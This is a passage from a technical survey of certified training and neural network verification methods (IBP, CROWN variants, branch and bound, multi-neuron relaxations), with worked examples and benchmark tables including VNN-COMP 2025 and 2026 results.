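Gowal and colleagues, who trained on interval bounds, also mixed in the ordinary loss:

$$\kappa\,L_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \kappa)\,L_{\text{robust}},$$

with $\kappa$ falling from 1 to 0.5 as $\epsilon$ grew. Without such measures, Zhang and colleagues report, training on interval bounds alone often diverges. Later work mostly dropped the transition in $\kappa$ as unnecessary. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched automatically over the training settings and found that the older methods gave their best combinations of clean and certified accuracy with the transition restored.

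### Do the neurons become stable?

The robust loss may work by making neurons stable, since a network without unstable neurons has an exact bound. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence for this. The paper tracks hBox, a relaxation that uses plain intervals at unstable neurons and exact linear expressions at stable ones. Its loss jumps whenever a neuron changes from one kind to the other. The jumps were frequent early in training and became rarer as the ReLUs stabilised. In training with CROWN, however, a larger share of the neurons stayed unstable throughout.

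A bound can be tight even when hidden units are unstable. At $w = 0$ in the example, both hidden units are still unstable, with limits $-0.5$ and $1.5$. The bound on margin B is exact because the worst input takes both units to their upper limit, where the relaxation has no error.

### From digits to colour photographs

Wong and Kolter's experiments used small networks. Wong and colleagues used their random projections to train larger ones. With ten projections, one pass through MNIST took less than a minute and under 700 megabytes of memory on a network that had previously needed gigabytes of memory and hours of training. Their largest CIFAR-10 network had about 107,000 hidden units and 4.2 million parameters.

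They also trained cascades. The first network trains on all the examples, and each later network trains on and classifies only the examples that the earlier ones could not certify. The table gives errors on CIFAR-10.

| ε | Network | Single: clean | Single: certified | Cascade: clean | Cascade: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Small | 38.91% | 52.75% | 39.35% | 39.35% |
| 2/255 | Large | 31.28% | 46.59% | 36.08% | 38.84% |
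| 2/255 | Residual | 31.72% | 46.11% | 35.93% | 36.41% |
| 8/255 | Small | 72.24% | 79.25% | 71.71% | 71.71% |
| 8/255 | Large | 80.56% | 83.43% | 79.14% | 79.24% |
| 8/255 | Residual | 71.33% | 78.22% | 70.77% | 70.95% |

The best earlier certified error at $2/255$ was 80%, from *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*. Wong and colleagues report reducing it to 46.1% with a single network and 36.4% with a cascade of networks. The cascade's clean error was about four percentage points higher than the single network's.

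At $8/255$ the bounds are informative, since a constant classifier would have an error of 90%, but the networks perform poorly. The large network had higher clean and certified error than the small one. Wong and colleagues attribute such results to over-regularisation. In a network with one hidden layer, the robust loss penalises $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute input coefficients, and in their trained networks this penalty drove many filters to exactly zero, so those filters added no capacity.

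### Penalising the looseness directly

The robust loss rewards a higher bound, whether the network has become more robust or the relaxation tighter. Zhu and colleagues added terms for tightness alone. They minimise

$$L_{\text{robust}} + \lambda \sum_t d_t + \gamma \sum_t r_t,$$

where the sums run over the rival classes, and $d$ and $r$ are their two measures of the distance from exactness. For margin B in the example, $d$ is $0.5 - \underline{B}(w)$ and $r$ is simply $w$, so the second penalty pushes the weight towards zero with constant force.

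| Network and ε | Certified error without penalties | With penalties | Clean error without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.1 | 4.47% | 3.65% | 1.19% | 1.09% |
| MNIST, two layers of 100, 0.1 | 14.85% | 13.32% | 3.65% | 4.73% |
| MNIST, two layers of 100, 0.3 | 61.39% | 56.05% | 33.16% | 26.10% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 2/255 | 45.78% | 45.19% | 29.42% | 29.76% |
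| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 74.04% | 73.74% | 59.73% | 59.82% |

The largest relative gain was on the small MNIST network, where certified error fell from 4.47% to 3.65%, an 18% reduction. With random projections, certified error on the same network fell only to 4.32%. The projections add noise to $l$ and $u$, and hence to the penalties. This noise is probably also part of the reason the gains on CIFAR-10 were small, since Zhu and colleagues had to use projections there.

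On the network with two layers of 100 neurons, the penalties lowered certified error by 10.3% and 8.7% of its value at the two radii. In the 22-CPU-year study of the single-neuron barrier, replacing the greedy dual with the full linear programme lowered it by 5.9% and 10.0% on networks of the same shape. Training for tightness thus reduced certified error about as much as the computationally demanding solver did, and it produced a network that Fast-Lin can verify with little computation.

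### The puzzle of interval bounds

On a normally trained network, interval bounds are usually far looser than Fast-Lin's, but they often make a better training loss. The table gives clean error followed by certified error, from figures collected by Zhang and colleagues.

| Dataset and ε | Linear bounds (Wong and colleagues) | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 14.87% / 43.1% | 2.12% / 8.47% | 1.82% / 7.02% |
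| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 31.72% / 46.11% | 38.54% / 55.21% | 28.48% / 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.33% / 78.22% | 59.41% / 71.22% | 54.02% / 66.94% |

IBP training does worse than the linear bounds at $2/255$ and better at the larger radii, by a factor of five on MNIST. The linear results come from different networks, so small differences in the table mean little, but architecture is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap.

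CROWN-IBP, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, combines the two kinds of bound. Interval arithmetic supplies the limits of the hidden neurons, and one backward pass with CROWN's lines bounds the margins. The training loss uses the weighted average

$$(1 - \beta)\,\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{m}_{\text{CROWN-IBP}},$$

which is still a valid lower bound on the margin. Normally $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0 while $\epsilon$ grows, so the tighter bound steadies the early stage, when intervals are at their worst, and pure IBP takes over. At $2/255$ on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 1 to the end.

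Zhang and colleagues conjectured that linear bounds over-regularise. When they trained a small digit classifier with the method of Wong and colleagues, the size of the weights in one layer did not grow, and it began to shrink when $\epsilon$ reached about 0.2, just as certified error began to rise. When they trained with CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the error stayed low. This fits the conjecture but does not explain why a tighter bound should regularise more.

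### Continuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues examined the optimisation and proved that, with a perfect optimiser, training with a strictly tighter relaxation can never lead to lower certified robustness. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, yet training with it gives lower certified robustness, so gradient descent must be failing to find the best weights.

In their main experiment, they trained the same convolutional digit classifier five times, each time with a different relaxation, and certified each network at $\epsilon = 0.3$ with the relaxation used to train it. The tightness score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against $\epsilon$ for a normally trained network. CROWN-IBP here means the version with $\beta = 1$ throughout.

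| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

Discontinuity comes from rules that switch abruptly. Suppose both hidden units in the running example have a common bias $b$ in place of 0.5. Their limits at $\epsilon = 1$ are $b - 2$ and $b + 2$, so CROWN's lower slope is 1 for positive $b$ and 0 for negative $b$. Its bound on margin A is $0.8 - 2(1 - b)$ when $b$ is just above zero and 0.8 when $b$ is just below, a jump of 2. At $b = 0.05$, the gradient with respect to $b$ is $+2$, so gradient ascent on this bound raises $b$, even though lowering $b$ to just below zero would raise the bound to 0.8.

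Sensitivity measures how complicated the bound can become as a function of the first layer's weights. IBP's bound on margin B is $0.5 - 2w$, a straight line, while Fast-Lin's is a quadratic divided by a linear function. In deeper networks, each further hidden layer can multiply the degree of Fast-Lin's fraction by three times the layer's width, while IBP's bound remains piecewise linear at any depth. The degree is only an upper limit on the complexity. However, Jovanović and colleagues also plotted the bounds of real networks along a gradient direction, and found a case where gradient descent got stuck at a poor local optimum of Fast-Lin's loss, although Fast-Lin's bound was tighter than IBP's at every point.

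The relaxations in the table differ in several ways at once, so the table alone cannot separate the causes. A more controlled experiment started from IBP and widened every interval before each ReLU by 1 on both sides, which gave a certified accuracy of 80.0%. In a second version, the added width was a sawtooth function of the interval's limits and never exceeded 1, which made the relaxation tighter but discontinuous. Accuracy rose slightly to 81.8% with coarse teeth, but fell to 57.0% with teeth a thousand times finer and varied widely between runs. A tighter relaxation with many discontinuities can therefore give lower certified accuracy than a looser, continuous one.

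The evidence on sensitivity is less direct. When Jovanović and colleagues modified relaxations to improve one property, they often made another worse, and none of the modified versions trained better than IBP.

### Smoother losses and the limits of each relaxation

If the shape of the loss is the problem, one can change it and keep the tight relaxation. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) averages the loss over random Gaussian changes. In the example with the jump, at $b = 0.05$, adding noise to $b$ with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the gradient of the bound from $+2$ to about $-5.7$ after averaging, so it now points towards the jump.

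The paper has two versions of the method. One needs only values of the loss, so it works even with relaxations that have no usable gradient. The other needs gradients but is much faster. With tight relaxations, the two versions beat the best existing methods on the same architecture in many settings. This is good evidence that the optimisation was at least part of the problem.

A perfect optimiser would still face a limit on what networks can represent. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked which piecewise linear functions some ReLU network can compute in such a way that a given relaxation finds the exact output range on every input box. For functions of one variable, tighter relaxations have a clear advantage:

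- IBP is exact for suitable networks computing any monotone function, but there are convex functions for which no network will do.
- CROWN-type lines and the triangle relaxation can handle all convex functions too. The triangle allows exponentially more networks for the same function, which gives training more solutions to find.
- Relaxations that treat several neurons together can handle every piecewise linear function with a single hidden layer.

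With two or more inputs, no single-neuron relaxation is exact even for every function that is both convex and monotone. One example is the maximum of two numbers, which can be written as $\max(x, y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$. If both inputs range from $-1$ to 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper limit of 2, but the true limit is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that for every finite ReLU network that computes this function, the relaxation is inexact on some box.

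The theorem is about exact bounds. An earlier result cited in the same paper shows that some networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region so closely that even IBP's range is correct to within any chosen error. Training on a tight single-neuron relaxation may therefore yield better networks than IBP training does at the same size, but it cannot remove the looseness entirely.

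### Mixing attacks with bounds

The most accurate certifiable ReLU networks now come from a compromise between adversarial and certified training. An attack gives a lower limit on the worst-case loss and IBP an upper limit. The method MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the two,

$$(1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

In the original example, the attack loss is 0.488 and the IBP loss is 1.780. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the mixed loss is 0.501, close to the attack loss. Its gradient with respect to $w$ comes entirely from the IBP term, so even this small share moves the network slightly towards weights that give tighter interval bounds.

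SABR, another method of this kind, runs IBP only on a small box within the ball, around the attacked input. Such losses may lie below the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. After training, a branch and bound verifier provides the proof by splitting the problem into cases until it can decide each one.

Two papers from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to make its last hidden layer resemble the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which trains the new network to reproduce, on attacked images, the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the clean ones. AD-CERT combines this objective with an IBP loss. The table shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy,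 as Melis and colleagues list them.

| Dataset and ε | IBP | MTL-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87% / 98.26% | 99.18% / 98.37% | – | 99.25% / 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54% / 93.80% | 98.74% / 93.90% | – | 98.85% / 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49% / 55.99% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 81.55% / 64.60% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51% / 35.28% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
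| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77% / 19.82% | 35.97% / 27.73% | 43.78% / 27.88% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

Mixing attacks with bounds adds eight points or more to both accuracies at the small radii, but it has added almost nothing to certified accuracy at $8/255$.

The order of the last three methods is much less certain. In six repetitions of CC-Dist at $8/255$, De Palma found a mean certified accuracy of 35.05%, with a confidence interval of half a point either way, as wide as the differences in that row. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist themselves at $2/255$, its certified accuracy was only 59.80%, almost five points below De Palma's result. They acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

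Results throughout this literature depend on how the methods were tuned. Kaulen and colleagues gave four established methods the same search budget and compared them over the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. MTL-IBP gained about two points on both measures on TinyImageNet, whereas the table shows AD-CERT ahead of it by less than half a point in certified accuracy. Researchers also commonly choose training settings by their results on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues chose them on separate images, every method did worse on CIFAR-10, so published accuracies overstate what these networks would achieve on new data.

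### The price, and an objection

Comparing the certifiable students in the AD-CERT experiments with their teachers shows how much performance is lost in making a network certifiable. The change from teacher to student is given in percentage points, and the attacks come from the AutoAttack collection.

| Dataset and ε | Teacher's clean accuracy | Change in clean accuracy | Change in accuracy under attack |
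|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | −0.58 | +0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | −9.46 | −4.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | −19.86 | −5.30 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | −6.72 | −2.02 |

On CIFAR-10 the student has lower clean accuracy and lower accuracy under attack than its teacher. Its advantage is that some of its predictions can be certified, whereas the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images for any of the teachers. The weight of the IBP term controls this trade-off. As Melis and colleagues lowered it on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose steadily. Certified accuracy rose at first, because the network made fewer mistakes, and then collapsed.

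A certified error therefore partly measures how well a network fits the verifier. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks with IBP and bounding them in three ways.

| Dataset and ε | Certified error with IBP | With CROWN | With Fast-Lin's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
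| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

At $\epsilon = 0.3$, Fast-Lin's bound is vacuous on a digit classifier that IBP proves robust on almost 90% of the images. Training has made interval bounds tight on this network, and Fast-Lin's linear bounds, which are tighter than interval bounds on ordinary networks, are looser here. Certified errors therefore cannot be used to rank networks by their true robustness unless the verifier is equally tight on each of them.

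The objection undermines the inference that a network with a lower certified error must be harder to attack. The certificates themselves remain valid, because a proof that no permitted change alters the prediction holds regardless of how the network was trained. Someone who needs such proofs still has good reason to train for them.

### Choosing for small and for large ε

For small perturbations, such as $2/255$ on CIFAR-10 or $1/255$ on TinyImageNet, training with a mixture of attacks and interval bounds is the best choice. In the comparison by Kaulen and colleagues, SABR was better when clean accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did. If an adversarially trained teacher is available, CC-Dist favours clean accuracy and AD-CERT certified accuracy. All these methods rely on branch and bound after training, but a limit of 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 250 on TinyImageNet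 was enough to reproduce the comparisons made with 1,000. If the certificate must come from a single fast calculation, CROWN-IBP with $\beta = 1$ is a reasonable alternative at these radii.

At $8/255$ on CIFAR-10, or 0.3 on MNIST, the simpler methods do almost as well as the more complex ones. Kaulen and colleagues found that well-tuned IBP and CROWN-IBP gave the strongest guarantees among networks with high clean accuracy at $8/255$, while SABR and MTL-IBP did slightly better when certified accuracy was the priority. Changing the architecture helps more than changing the loss. SortNet, whose outputs by design cannot change by more than the input does, has a clean accuracy of 54.84% and a certified accuracy of 40.39% at $8/255$, almost five points above the best ReLU network in the table. At $2/255$ its certified accuracy is only 56.94%, well below that of the ReLU networks trained on mixtures.

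## Tightening the bound when the network cannot be retrained

If the network is fixed, only the verifier can change. The options below are listed roughly in order of increasing computation, and they remove different causes of looseness.

Alpha-CROWN is the first method to try. When its search includes the hidden limits, it reduces the losses due to poor slopes and loose limits, but it needs repeated backward passes. It cannot help with margin B, which the single-neuron barrier keeps at $-0.25$ as long as each triangle covers its neuron's whole range.

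### Splitting unstable neurons

Branch and bound shortens the range by splitting an unstable neuron into two cases, $z \ge 0$ and $z \le 0$, and bounding each separately. The neuron is linear in each case, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. If the bound for a case is still zero or less, the search splits that case again at another neuron. The lowest bound among the current cases is valid for the whole ball, so stopping early still gives a sound bound.

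For margin B, suppose first that $z_1 \le 0$. The first unit then outputs zero and the second at most 2.5, so the margin is at least 1.0. If $z_1 \ge 0$, the first unit passes its input through, but the upper edge still applies to the second:

$$B \ge 3.5 - z_1 - 0.625\,(z_2 + 1.5) = 1.75 - 1.625\,x_1 - 0.375\,x_2 \ge -0.25.$$

The split has not improved the bound in this case, so we split $z_2$ as well. With both units on, $B = 2.5 - 2x_1 \ge 0.5$. With $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_2 \le 0$, $B = 3.5 - z_1 \ge 1.0$. The three final cases have bounds of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0, which together certify the input against rival B, something no choice of slopes could do.

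### Split constraints as multipliers

This calculation used each split only to make a neuron linear, but a split also restricts the inputs. For example, $z_1 \le 0$ means $x_1 + x_2 \le -0.5$, so $z_2$ cannot exceed 2, yet the bound of 1.0 was computed as if $z_2$ could reach 2.5. CROWN cannot use such constraints, and older verifiers handled them by calling a linear programming solver for every case.

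Beta-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses a Lagrange multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ instead. It adds $\beta z$ to the margin for a split $z \le 0$, and $-\beta z$ for a split $z \ge 0$. The added term is never positive on the inputs that belong to the case, so the minimum of the sum is still a valid lower bound. In the backward pass this only means adding $\beta$ or $-\beta$ to one coefficient. For $z_1 \le 0$ the expression to minimise over the box is

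$$3.5 - 0.625\,(z_2 + 1.5) + \beta z_1,$$

and its minimum is $1 + 0.5\,\beta$ for $\beta$ up to 0.625, after which it falls. The best bound is therefore 1.3125. Multipliers can also tighten the hidden limits. Here they reduce the range of $z_2$ to between $-1$ and 2, and the bound becomes exact.

| Case | No multipliers | With β | With β, limits updated | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 \le 0$ | 1.0 | 1.3125 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
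| $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2$ not split | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \ge 0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \le 0$ | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The equivalence with the dual linear programme still holds after the change. Wang and colleagues prove that $\beta$ is the dual variable of the split constraint. With $l$ and $u$ fixed, optimising $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together gives the optimum of the linear programme over the triangles with the split constraints added. When $\beta = 0$, the method is ordinary CROWN.

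Once the search has split every unstable neuron, beta-CROWN reaches the true minimum of each case, whereas CROWN may not, as the last row shows. Beta-CROWN can also detect cases that no input satisfies. Suppose the network had a third unit receiving $x_1$, and the search reached the case $z_1 \le 0$, $z_2 \le 0$, $x_1 \ge 0$. The first two conditions add up to $2x_1 + 1 \le 0$, which contradicts the third. With multipliers $t$, $t$ and $2t$, the added terms equal $t(z_1 + z_2) - 2t\,x_1 = t$, so the bound grows without limit as $t$ increases, and the search can discard the case.

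α,β-CROWN, the tool built on this method, has since added a routine that uses the constraints to tighten hidden-layer bounds and discard parts of cases that need no further work. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' report that the routine can reduce both problem size and running time by over 50% in one control application.

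### Many cheap cases or few tight ones

Beta-CROWN's main advantage is speed, because it can bound thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. The table shows averages over 100 robustness questions about one CIFAR-10 network, with a one-hour limit per question. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing the next neuron to split. BaBSR estimates how much each split would raise the bound, and FSB tests the most promising candidates by computing their bounds.

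| Bound used in each case | Time | Cases | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming solver, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| CROWN bounds without split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| Beta-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| Beta-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The figures for the older methods come from their own developers, so hardware may explain part of the difference. Even so, beta-CROWN with FSB processed about 4,000 times as many cases per second as the linear programming solver. Beta-CROWN with FSB answered over 90% of the questions within ten seconds, and a few hard ones account for most of its average time.

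A verifier can also split the input box. Cutting the example at $x_1 = 0$ changes the hidden limits to $(-0.5, 2.5)$ on the right half and $(-1.5, 1.5)$ on the left. Fast-Lin's bounds on margin B are then 0.167 and 1.5, both positive, so two cases are enough. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial from May 2026, recommends splitting for controllers, whose inputs are a few physical quantities, and reports that one graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes simultaneously. Splitting is infeasible for photographs, because cutting each of $n$ pixel values just once produces $2^n$ boxes.

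### Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs

Splitting removes the relaxation error at one neuron at a time. A tighter relaxation reduces it at all of them. The triangle depends only on the sum $z$ that enters a neuron. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, instead relax the neuron as a function of all its inputs, each of which has known limits. For the first hidden unit in the example, the smallest convex region keeps the two lower edges of the triangle and replaces the upper edge with

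$$h_1 \le x_1 + 0.25\,x_2 + 1.25, \qquad h_1 \le 0.25\,x_1 + x_2 + 1.25.$$

Because the ReLU is convex, it is enough to check these inequalities at the four corners of the box. The second unit has the same pair with $-x_2$ in place of $x_2$, so

$$h_1 + h_2 \le (0.25\,x_1 + x_2 + 1.25) + (0.25\,x_1 - x_2 + 1.25) = 0.5\,x_1 + 2.5 \le 3.$$

Hence $B \ge 0.5$, which is the exact minimum, and no splitting is needed. At $x = (1, 0)$, the triangle relaxation allowed each unit to output 1.875, but the new inequalities allow only its actual output, 1.5. This does not contradict the barrier theorem, which applies only to relaxations that depend on a neuron's inputs only through their weighted sum.

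For a neuron with weights $w_i$ and bias $b$, let $p_i$ be the end of input $i$'s range that makes $z$ smaller and $q_i$ the other end. For a set $I$ of inputs, let $\ell(I)$ be the value of $z$ when the inputs in $I$ are at $p_i$ and the rest at $q_i$. There is one inequality for each set $I$ and further input $j$ such that $\ell(I) \ge 0$ but adding $j$ to the set would make the value negative:

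$$h \le \sum_{i \in I} w_i\,(x_i - p_i) + \ell(I)\,\frac{x_j - p_j}{q_j - p_j}.$$

A neuron with two inputs has at most two of these inequalities, but one with 20 can have more than 1.8 million. A solver can find the tightest one at a given trial point without listing them all. It sorts the inputs by how far each has moved from $p_i$ towards $q_i$, and adds them to $I$ in that order until the next one would make $\ell$ negative. That next input is $j$, and $I$ and $j$ together give the tightest inequality. A refined version of this method takes linear time.

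Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this relaxation. OptC2V adds violated inequalities to a linear programme, and FastC2V selects one inequality for each neuron during a backward pass like Fast-Lin's. In their experiments, FastC2V verified more inputs than any method limited to the triangle relaxation could. The new relaxation is still inexact in deeper layers because it allows a neuron's inputs to vary independently within their bounds.

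Branch and bound can also use the tighter relaxation. Active Set solves the relaxation's dual while keeping only a small fraction of its many multipliers at a time. On the CIFAR-10 network above, with BaBSR, it needed an average of 12,005 cases and 382 seconds, compared with 195,480 cases and 808 seconds for a dual solver for the ordinary triangles. The tighter bound therefore reduced the total time even though each case took longer. However, beta-CROWN was faster still, despite needing many more cases.

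### Relaxing several neurons together

Other methods constrain the outputs of several neurons in a layer jointly, which recovers some of the dependence between them that triangle relaxations lose. kPoly and PRIMA do this for small groups of neurons. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that link neurons, to its bound propagation. It can derive some of them from cases it has already ruled out.

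Even relaxing an entire layer at once does not always give the exact answer. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* proves this with a network on the box $[-1, 1]^2$ whose first layer outputs

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5\,x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5\,x_2 - 0.5),$$

and whose later layers compute $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$. The true minimum is 1. The first layer can output $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, so any convex region that contains its outputs also contains their midpoint $(1, 1)$, where the final value is 0. No input produces that midpoint, but a relaxation that links only neighbouring layers cannot exclude it. Multiplying the output by $T$ raises the true minimum to $T$ and leaves the bound at 0, so the error has no limit. The paper extends the result to relaxations that cover any fixed number of layers together, and to sigmoid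 and tanh networks.

The paper also gives two ways around the problem. One is to cut the input region into convex pieces. In the example, cutting the box where each of the two first-layer units switches on gives four pieces. The first layer is linear on each piece, so its outputs there form a convex set and the bounds are exact. The paper proves that multi-neuron relaxations need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones.

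The other way is to add a polynomial number of specially designed ReLUs that leave the network's function unchanged. A strong enough layerwise relaxation is then exact on the enlarged network, which no single-neuron relaxation can achieve in general. Verification is still hard, because the relaxation must describe how a whole layer behaves, and computing it is hard unless P = NP.

### Semidefinite and mixed-integer solvers

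Semidefinite relaxations certified adversarially trained digit classifiers that the linear programme could not, but they become very slow on larger networks. Wang and colleagues compared SDP-FO, a semidefinite solver, with other methods on adversarially trained convolutional networks. The table gives the share of 200 test images that each method certified, and the upper limit on that share implied by PGD's successful attacks.

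| Network and ε | CROWN | SDP-FO | PRIMA | Beta-CROWN with splitting | Limit from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A, 0.3 | 1.0% | 43.4% | 44.5% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, 2/255 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B, 2/255 | 21.5% | 32.8% | 38.0% | 46.5% | 65.0% |

On the MNIST network, CROWN took 0.1 seconds per image, beta-CROWN 21 seconds, PRIMA 136 seconds and SDP-FO more than 20 hours. CROWN's certified error on this network is 99%, which is vacuous. Splitting reduces it to 29.5% without changing the weights.

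Mixed-integer programming gives exact answers when the solver finishes, but MIPplanet, one such solver, left 68% of the questions about the CIFAR-10 network in the earlier comparison unanswered after an hour. The method is still useful on small networks, where α,β-CROWN uses it, starting from α-CROWN's bounds on the hidden units.

### How the number of cases grows

The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. Let a network consist of $n$ copies of the running example, each with its own two inputs, and let its margin be the sum of their B margins. Each copy that the search has not split contributes $-0.25$ to the bound from the triangles, and each copy that it has split contributes at most 3.5, the value with both units off. The search must therefore split more than $n/15$ copies before a case can have a positive bound, so it ends with at least $2^{n/15}$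 cases. For 1,500 copies, that is more than $2^{100}$.

Other methods handle the same network easily. Bounding each copy separately takes three cases per copy, or 4,500 in total, and the inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues need no case splitting. The exponential growth is a property of this kind of search and does not prove that every exact method must be as slow. Such claims usually rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026.

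The search can also run out of time on networks trained for certification. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe six networks trained with MTL-IBP. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 images undecided. On a wide CIFAR-10 network at $2/255$, it left 14.3% undecided.

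### What verifiers achieved in 2026

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. According to De Palma, the leading branch and bound verifiers have converged on the same design of fast linear bounds, with Lagrangian terms for the extra constraints.

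Many of the competition's networks had some form of certified training. The CIFAR-100 residual networks, for example, used CROWN during training, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary networks. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on four benchmarks whose networks are closer to ones not trained for certification. α,β-CROWN ran on a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

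| Network | Parameters | Permitted change | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 inputs | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Boxes in 30 dimensions around rephrased sentences | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | ε = 1/255 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
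| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 input values | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu networks date from the time of Reluplex, when some of these problems took days to solve. The safeNLP classifiers, which were adversarially trained, show most clearly what splitting adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack, then CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, found all 662 counterexamples but only 161 of the 418 proofs. These networks have one hidden layer, so the limits on their hidden neurons are exact, and 161 should be close to the most proofs the single-neuron barrier allows. Splitting supplied the other 257.

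The two transformers were also trained adversarially, one of them with a small interval term in its loss. The 123 proofs do not give a certified accuracy, because the benchmark's organisers had removed images that a CROWN-like method could prove easily or that PGD could attack. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 images. I treat 123 as the safer figure because the competition marked ten of ACT's answers elsewhere as incorrect, and a benchmark without the attackable images is unlikely to expose a verifier that reports false proofs.

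VGG16 is the largest network here by far, and all 18 proofs are informative for the changes they cover. But some of those changes affect only a single pixel, and the competition report gives neither the values of $\epsilon$ nor the training method. The result shows that linear bounds can be computed for a network with 138 million parameters, but not that such a network is robust to changes of a useful size across the whole image.

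Success on one network also does not reliably predict success on another. Beta-CROWN certified 44% and 46.5% of the images on the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks above at $2/255$, while De Palma's verifier certified only 1.2% on a different one at the same $\epsilon$.

For $\ell_2$ perturbations, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports verified accuracy 2 to 11.5% above that of SDP-CROWN with a similar amount of computation. Its method also gives informative results on networks trained without any limit on how much they amplify changes in their input, for which SDP-CROWN's bounds are too loose. On small MNIST networks of this type, the method certified almost as many images as the upper bound obtained from PGD.

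Memory now limits the size of network that can be verified as much as time does. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) divided the weights of wide networks between two graphics processors, which reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% and left the bounds identical to the last bit. A second scheme also divided the coefficient matrices and halved peak memory, but it had to use interval arithmetic for some limits on hidden neurons, and on a six-layer digit classifier the bounds changed by more than 700. During branch and bound, the slopes $\alpha$ stored for individual neurons took up more memory than the weights, so dividing the weights alone will not be enough to verify much larger networks.
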